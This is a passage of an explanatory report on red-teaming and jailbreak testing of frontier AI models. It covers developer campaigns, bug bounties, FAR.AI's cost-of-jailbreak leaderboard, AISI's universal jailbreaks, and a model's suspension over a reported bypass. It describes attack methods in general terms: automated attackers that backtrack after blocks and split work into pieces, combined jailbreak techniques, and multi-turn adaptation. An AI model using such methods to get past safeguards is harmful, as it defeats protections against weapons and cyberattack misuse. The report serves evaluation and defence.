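Developers test for these dangers by measuring what their models can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of Google's warning levels, and concluded that Gemini 3.8 Flash was unlikely to either, since it had no meaningful new capabilities. This kind of assessment addresses how dangerous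 a model's help would be, but doesn't show whether the model would refuse to give that help when the request includes a photograph.

OpenAI's capability results suggest that this gap matters. In a test of multimodal troubleshooting in virology, GPT-6 Sol got 50.6% right and GPT-6 Luna 49.1%. Both scores are well above 31%, which OpenAI uses as its threshold for High capability. OpenAI expects people seeking weapons to need repeated help with troubleshooting, and someone whose experiment has failed might send a photo of the result. In describing its biology refusal and jailbreak tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the requests included an image.

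OpenAI may have tested this without publishing the results. Its public account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna summarises an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. Refusal rates for each type of input could be among those details, because an attacker could use them to choose whether to type, photograph or speak a request. But outsiders need these rates to judge whether safeguards developed mainly on text also work on photographs. OpenAI could share them in confidence with outside testers, who already see which of its safeguards blocked each request.

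## How do developers attack their own systems before release?

Developers attack their own products before release and get outsiders to do the same, which they call red-teaming. They do this to estimate how long a skilled attacker would need to break a model's safeguards, which a fixed set of test questions can't show. OpenAI has described its red-teaming campaign for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has described one for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5.

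### The steps of a campaign

A campaign starts with threat scenarios, which describe who might misuse the model and what help they would need. OpenAI wrote three for biological and chemical weapons, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. It used them to map the stages of making a weapon so it could test the safeguards at each stage. OpenAI keeps the scenarios secret because they could help an attacker, but it showed them to selected outsiders for criticism. It is writing four more for future models that might help an expert create a new pathogen. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to learn where such a project would get stuck.

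The developer then writes target tasks that testers try to get the model to complete. Anthropic's tasks for Fable 5 included exploiting a software flaw, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability. The publisher of the reading assistant would likewise have to check that the assistant knows how a novel ends, because otherwise a tester who fails to extract the ending learns nothing about its safeguards.

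Testers also need a grading guide that defines success. In cybersecurity, software can often grade an attempt by checking whether the exploit works. ExploitBench, which both companies use, tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It automatically checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. Testers can't safely try out a model's instructions for a biological weapon, so the guide for biology has to specify, for example, how much detail makes an answer dangerous.

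Testers then get access to the product, or to a version that shows them more than a customer would see, and submit their attacks. The developer reproduces and grades each attack, fixes the weakness, and runs the attack again to check the fix. It also keeps the attack to try on later models.

In practice, these steps overlap. Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from its own automated attackers to the training data for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. OpenAI was still running a new wave of attacks against Astra two days before its release.

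### The campaign for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI attacked Astra while its biological and cyber safeguards were running. It reran known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and had automated attackers search for new techniques. It focused on attacks that might work across many tasks and over long interactions.

On ExploitBench, neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit. Astra had the ability, since it scores 100% on that benchmark with the more permissive Daybreak Blue access. But this was the easiest part of the campaign to pass, because OpenAI had already seen the old attacks and could prepare for them.

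The search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and is still testing them against new attacks. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how widely each one worked.

One measured part of the automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, which is as much computing as a thousand Nvidia A100 chips would do in a little over eight days. The whole effort used more, because the estimate covers only Astra's computing and not that of the attacking models. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip per hour, the measured part would cost about $300,000, which is a lot for a lone criminal but very little for a government.

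The figure of 200,000 hours measures effort, and it is weak evidence of robustness unless we also know how many jailbreaks those hours produced. Finding two jailbreaks in that time would be a very different result from finding 200.

Four private red-teaming firms, which OpenAI doesn't name, also attacked Astra. They had tested earlier OpenAI models, so they knew the company's policies and grading criteria. They used both people and automated tools, and with grey-box access they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock help that the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work well. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI checked this first on a small part of ExploitBench and then on all of it.

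That is encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or how many hours the firms worked. It is also unclear why OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks when the firms found none that qualified. The internal attackers could see more and may have had far more computing power. OpenAI may also have fixed those weaknesses before the firms reached them, or the jailbreaks it found might not have met the criteria either.

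### SecureBio's test

SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmful and benign requests. According to OpenAI, 17.1% of the harmful requests got through, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 4.7% of the benign requests were refused, up from 1%.

A refusal here can be an outright block or a "soft" refusal, which is a response that a jury of models judges not to have really answered the question. The 17.1% isn't a rate of dangerous help. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers that got through varied widely in risk, and SecureBio may also want models to refuse more requests than OpenAI wants them to. But an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for a request that the product already answers, so testing that looks only for jailbreaks would miss these cases.

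### The campaign for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

The table shows what each group of testers tried, as of the launch in June 2026.

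| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another technique | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
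| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No tasks completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No help with any single-message harmful request |

The UK AI Security Institute, which tested the launch version separately, had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

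Much of this evidence comes from Opus 4.8, which stood in for Fable 5 in the public bounty. It ran with Fable 5's classifier but with a probe trained on its own activations, so the safeguards were similar but not identical. The bounty's figures work out to about 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts were probably quick tries rather than planned attacks. A thousand hours is about half a working year for one person, and a team of ten could put in that much time in two and a half weeks.

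Anthropic acknowledges that the bounty participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and that they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule also limited the number of attempts in the private bounty. That bounty was so difficult that Anthropic is continuing it as hourly paid work to keep people interested.

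The Firefox exploit is probably the most serious result. Trajectory Labs, a professional team, built custom software around the model and tried repeatedly until it exploited a flaw in the browser. The team had already developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version, which is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would last several days.

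The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusals. It directed the target model through a task, backtracked whenever a safeguard blocked it, and split the work into smaller pieces. With the attacker's help, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks under its ordinary safeguards and Opus 4.8 completed 57%, compared with 5% for Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server, and that Anthropic hadn't yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in the production system.

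Anthropic also tested how its classifiers respond when nobody tries to evade them. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, but only after an average of 27 turns. An attacker may get some early work done before being blocked, although turning a flaw into a working exploit can take hundreds of turns.

Three days after launch, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 over the technique from Amazon's researchers, which the campaign had missed. Anthropic considered that jailbreak minor, so it doesn't contradict the company's claim about universal jailbreaks. But it suggests that 100,000 attempts at a chosen set of tasks can miss a weakness that outsiders soon reveal.

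Some jailbreak claims are also weaker than they look. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't written some of them. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Opus may have written the examples that Fable 5 didn't, since the product switches to Opus after a block.

### What people find and what programs find

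Programs are much better than people at making many attempts. At the public bounty's pace of 100 attempts an hour, a person would need about 100 hours, on average, to find an attack that works once in 10,000 tries. A program running 1,000 copies at the same pace would need about six minutes. Programs can also rerun every old jailbreak each time the developer changes a safeguard, which would be tedious and expensive for people to do.

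However, an attacking program mostly explores what its training rewards. GPT-Red, for example, got no reward for implausible conversations, so its training did little to encourage the odd inputs that a person might think of. People can also notice that a rule is ambiguous, or attack the software around the model instead of the model. ALICE's finding about inconsistent blocking is one example, since no task was completed and a success rate would not have revealed the problem. 10a Labs noticed that the classifiers responded not just to risky keywords but also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces appeared together. Anthropic learns more from that observation than it would from a count of failures.

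In the Fable 5 tests, the automated attacker completed some tasks and the private bounty's participants completed none, but this doesn't show which kind of attacker is better, because only the automated one could go back after a block. Trajectory Labs succeeded by having people devise the approach and software repeat it. Expert testers had also used automated tools when they broke an earlier design of Anthropic's classifiers.

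Anthropic also combines people and programs in its general safety tests. Its policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user in a long conversation. Each risk area has its own grading guide. This approach lets Anthropic draw on the experts' knowledge of how real abusers behave and repeat the conversation as often as it likes.

### Harsher than a real attack, and milder

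Inside information makes a test harsher. Ordinary users who get a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped them, so they may waste hours changing the wrong thing. The firms that tested Astra could see which stage had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's internal attackers could also read its safeguard policies and Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Testers can also fail thousands of times without losing their accounts.

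In other ways, a test is milder than real-world abuse. A test campaign lasts days or weeks, while a product may be on sale for months. Four firms attacked Astra before release, but a popular product has millions of users, so it would face many attackers even if only a tiny fraction of them tried to abuse it.

Testers also have different motives from criminals. A tester wants a jailbreak that meets the developer's criteria, while a criminal wants one particular result and may accept partial help. In the Fable 5 bounty, participants could use other models, but the model under test had to do all the key intellectual work. The rule is sensible because otherwise nobody could tell which model had failed, but a criminal can divide the work among several models.

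Neither company reports how well the same testers perform with and without inside information, so it is hard to know how far the extra access makes up for having less time and fewer people. A developer could find out by giving half of its testers only what a customer sees.

Because attackers have more time after release, both companies keep testing and monitoring their models. Anthropic requires that all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models, including traffic from business customers, be kept for 30 days. The company says this will help it find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

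### Did testers use images, audio or video?

OpenAI doesn't mention images, audio or video in its account of the jailbreak campaign for Astra. Its separate image test used a fixed set of requests, not attackers who adapt. Anthropic doesn't mention images in its account of the Fable 5 campaign either. Bounty participants worked in Claude Code, a programming tool, and some may have tried screenshots, but Anthropic reports no separate result for these. OpenAI's red-teamers did attack the GPT-Live voice models through speech, but the company published no success rates.

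The omission probably matters less for cyberattacks, which consist mostly of code and commands, than for biology, where a user might send photographs of a failed experiment.

### Bug bounties and their terms

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Software companies have long run them for security flaws, and a few AI companies now run separate ones for jailbreaks.

The jailbreak bounties have a narrow scope. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also accepts cybersecurity reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, which handles such reports for many companies. Anthropic isn't interested in techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, because it publishes those instructions itself.

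Bounty payments have risen. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the safeguards it was testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*), and its top reward is now $45,000. Gray Swan, which runs the Fable 5 bounty with Anthropic, also holds public contests, the newest with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

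OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in its software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is nearly four times Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak.

The secrecy terms draw the most complaints. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe them from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. To join a weapons bounty, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

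Under these terms, a researcher who isn't accepted or won't sign has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak. A researcher who does sign may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves, by rules that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts companies to play down severity, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Researchers also face legal risk, since trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies.

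Some secrecy is necessary because a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and the answers it produced stay dangerous afterwards. But to judge the safeguards, outsiders need to know that a jailbreak existed and how long the fix took, so those facts shouldn't stay secret permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep prompts and answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

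Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 already has looser terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies about it. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure after the government restricted Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are worse than biological ones. The timing fits their explanation, but they offer no direct evidence.

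Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Users can flag a bad answer inside the product, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found no way to explain the technique that produced it and got no acknowledgement. The safety results in Google's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash don't measure how much work it would take to break the model's safeguards.

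xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asks people to report problems with its models by email. Barton-Cooper says he did so in October 2025, with redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

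## What do independent testers find, and do they agree with developers?

Tests that a developer runs or pays for usually cover only its own models, so they are of little use for comparing it with its rivals. FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have both attacked models from several companies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, while AISI has reported finding one in every system it had tested. These results can both be right, because the two groups attacked in very different ways.

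### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

FAR.AI's team collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the team tried only 1,500 on each model. The software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The team ran them all through the companies' ordinary APIs.

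The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI counts a combination as a universal jailbreak if it gets real help with at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. It tried the remaining combinations on 24 requests, then ran those still left on all 72.

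FAR.AI calculates its headline cost by dividing the amount spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The search found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each, which implies totals of about $3,650 and $5,000. The averages therefore differ mostly because the attacks worked more often on Grok, and partly because Gemini was more expensive to query.

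An abuser needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimates what an attacker would spend before finding the first. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and tests the promising ones on 103, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a technique that works 85% of the time and one that works 75%. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the first check, N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. R corrects for near-duplicates. If ten successful attacks are all versions of one idea, the attacker has to find that idea, which is harder than finding any one of ten unrelated weaknesses.

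Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first check, one in 50 passes both, and R is 1.5. The attacker would then expect to spend

$0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $26

The table shows FAR.AI's estimates for random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
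| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means that the search found nothing. FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The figure is the same for every model and domain where the search failed, so it depends more on the size of the test than on the model. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be about 0.3%, or some 300,000 out of 100 million.

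The red-teamer's combinations did far better than random ones. Of the 500, 385 were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were universal for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted both kinds of search.

### Reading the headline figures

FAR.AI says in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew harmful information from every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this. In the report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and neither random search nor the red-teamer found a biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

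The announcement also gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards, while the table gives $206. The $24 is apparently a simple average, and the $206 is the expected cost to an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break by simple average, but the most expensive of its four broken domains by expected cost. The widely quoted hundredfold gap between models also mixes the two measures, comparing a simple average for Grok with a lower bound on expected cost. When expected cost is used for every model, the two strongest cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini.

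These choices don't change the order of the models. When FAR.AI varied its assumptions, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro was next, and the other two remained unbroken. But an attacker who skipped the first check and fully tested every candidate would expect to pay $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini, and that safeguard would then count as strong under FAR.AI's colour scheme.

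FAR.AI's test was less likely to detect a jailbreak in biology than in cyber, because its automated judge missed 33% of the biology answers that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks, compared with 11% in cyber. A technique that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67% if the judge missed a third of its successes, which is below the 75% bar. The judge can't have missed that many for every technique, because the red-teamer found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

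Targeted filtering probably explains more of the biology result. When FAR.AI sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's API blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini could answer, and xAI's blocked at least 80%. Neither API blocked any of the cyber requests. Both companies seem to have defended biology first, which fits the uneven investment Davies described.

The blocking rates also show that Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models differently. Anthropic's API blocked every request in every domain. OpenAI's blocked most biology and cyber requests but almost no chemical ones, so either Sol must have refused the chemical requests or a later safeguard must have stopped them. By contrast, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 more technical requests without any jailbreak when FAR.AI tried each one ten times.

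FAR.AI's test contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure how much of a model's resistance comes from blocking requests too broadly. That matters for Fable 5, which was still blocking almost all biology questions in July.

### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 fail to meet it. The standard requires that no technique in FAR.AI's collection, and no readily discoverable combination of them, reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

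The standard covers only attacks that other companies' products already withstand. Timm and colleagues recommend defences already in use, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. FAR.AI argues that companies could copy these defences, so failing the standard reflects too little investment rather than an unsolved scientific problem. This argument is persuasive for the attacks tested. But the standard sets no limit on refusals of legitimate requests, so a company could easily meet it by making its product much less useful.

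Passing is also weak evidence of security. FAR.AI left out all attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, although it cites Zhu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks reduce a model's ability less as models improve.

Some of the attacks turned the request into a picture of text, but FAR.AI reports no separate result for them and doesn't mention audio or video. The leaderboard therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a photograph of a failed experiment gets past safeguards that would stop a typed description.

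FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It printed no replies from them.

### Do other testers put the models in the same order?

Other testers broadly agree with FAR.AI about which companies are ahead. The security company F5 (2026) put Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. GPT-5.2 also did far better than Grok 4.1 Fast in XSafeAI's earlier tests.

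Cisco's tests of 15 closed models show that letting an attacker adapt over a conversation can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time in a single message and 73% when the attacker could continue the conversation. The success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, it fell from a fairly high rate for single messages to about 8% for conversations, the lowest of all the models.

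Reasoning settings also affect robustness. Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and about half as often with it on. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 with reasoning at its highest setting, so the model might be even easier to break at a lower one.

FAR.AI's July results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4. For newer models, Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's chemical or biological safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's rates were 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological safeguards, while those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. OpenAI is still ahead, but these figures can't be used to tell whether Google has narrowed the gap since July, because FAR.AI tested for universal jailbreaks, which are different from the breaks Gray Swan counts.

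Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. But Gray Swan also works for developers and built some of its newest benchmarks with Nvidia.

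### The UK AI Security Institute's record

AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's review of its first two years, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that its experts were taking longer to find them for certain models and kinds of request. One example is the increase from ten minutes to more than seven hours that Davies described.

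Davies attributes such improvements mainly to companies' work on safeguards. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better. FAR.AI's results fit this, since the random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. Davies also reported large differences between providers. Some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours.

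AISI's 2026 results include tests of models that FAR.AI failed to break. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

The security company Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model apparently did as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the jailbreaks, but AISI expected further work to find similar ones.

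*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 as reporting that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, so it is weaker evidence than the results for the two OpenAI models. AISI has also shown that attacks on deployed classifiers can be automated.

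For its newest results, from December 2026, AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to find out what the model could do (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The results therefore don't show how well the model resists jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

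AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models before release. In a joint assessment listed among AISI's publications, the two institutes found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, trails the leading closed US models in cyber capability. This result is about capability rather than safeguards, but it is relevant to how much safeguards achieve, because an abuser who switches from a guarded model to Kimi K3 gets a weaker tool.

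### How one group finds nothing and another always succeeds

The two groups differ in what they could see, how they attacked and what they counted.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary API | Often much deeper, by arrangement with the developer |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations per model | Experts who adapt, sometimes with automated tools |
| Effort | Several hundred thousand prompts across the models | Minutes to days per model |
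| Universal jailbreak | Works on at least 75% of requests in one domain | Works across a range of harmful requests |

The most important difference is probably that AISI's experts can adapt. An expert can study why an attack failed and change it, while FAR.AI's software sent its next attack regardless of how the last one had failed. An expert's success after six hours is therefore consistent with none of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks succeeding.

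AISI has also had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't get. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could attack the others separately. An outsider might need much longer than six hours to find the same jailbreak, or might never find it. AISI's access may have been different in the cyber tests of GPT-5.5, so it isn't clear how much that result depended on this kind of help.

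Timing could also explain part of the disagreement. AISI attacked GPT-5.5 in April, and FAR.AI tested it in the week of June 29, after OpenAI had updated its safeguards. Those updates might have stopped some of FAR.AI's attacks, although FAR.AI mostly adapted its techniques from public ones that OpenAI had probably prepared for anyway.

Such comparisons are harder because there are no common definitions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

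Independent testers and developers disagree less about the facts than this might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic reported AISI's successful attacks in their own system cards, and both say they expect some jailbreaks to remain. FAR.AI's results support the developers' claim that common, publicly known attacks no longer work reliably. AISI's results show that a skilled and well-informed team could still get past the safeguards within hours or days, at least until the developer fixed the weakness involved.

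Google's published results don't address the question. Its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports small changes in safety scores since the previous model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro across both kinds of search. Google's reported changes can be accurate even with that many jailbreaks.

### Is the cost of breaking a model the right measure?

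Unlike a success rate, the cost of getting past a model's safeguards can be compared with what an attacker has to spend and stands to gain. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the simulated network had a median running cost of $168. If getting past the safeguards added $58 to such an attack, it would deter hardly anyone. An extra $14,200 would deter many criminals, but not a government. These figures come from different models, and nobody has published the cost of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards.

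The main weakness of FAR.AI's estimate is that it measures the cost of discovering a jailbreak, which has to be paid only once. If a group spends $14,200 on a technique and shares it with a thousand people, the cost is $14.20 each. Until the developer fixes the flaw, anyone who finds the technique on a public forum can use it for almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale allows for this by scoring how easy a jailbreak is to find separately from how easy it is to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

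Knowledge makes an attack cheaper to find, even when nobody shares a finished one. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's combinations. Someone with his experience would probably find a universal attack on the first or second try, and would pay for little more than checking that it was reliable.

That experience is hard to price. If an expert charged $200 an hour, six hours of work on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200. But the six hours don't include the years AISI's team spent learning to do this, and a lone abuser can't simply hire that team. Davies's ten minutes also exclude earlier learning, because his team used a public attack it already knew.

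FAR.AI's cost estimate can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a company halved its API prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model would halve too, even if its safeguards stayed the same. The estimate even falls slightly when FAR.AI requires a more reliable jailbreak, partly because greater reliability takes fewer tests to confirm. It also excludes the cost of building FAR.AI's software and of replacing banned accounts. Replacing accounts could be the largest expense for someone who needs months of help.

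A single price for an attack therefore leaves out too much, although it is a better basis for comparing companies than their own success rates. Separate prices would be more useful for an attacker who copies a known technique, one who uses software like FAR.AI's, and an expert team that adapts. Each price would be published with the share of legitimate requests that the same safeguards refuse. FAR.AI has measured the price of an attack using software for four models, all of which now have successors, and AISI has measured expert time for several. Nobody has published all of these figures for the same version of one model.

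## How is the seriousness of a jailbreak judged?

The cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A jailbreak that costs a dollar to find may only unlock help that other products give freely, while an expensive one may enable an attack nobody could otherwise carry out. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

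### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for invited users. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected.

On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

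Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order, an export control directive, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

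Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement reached after weeks of negotiation.

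### What Anthropic and the government disagreed about

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was trivial. On June 12, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

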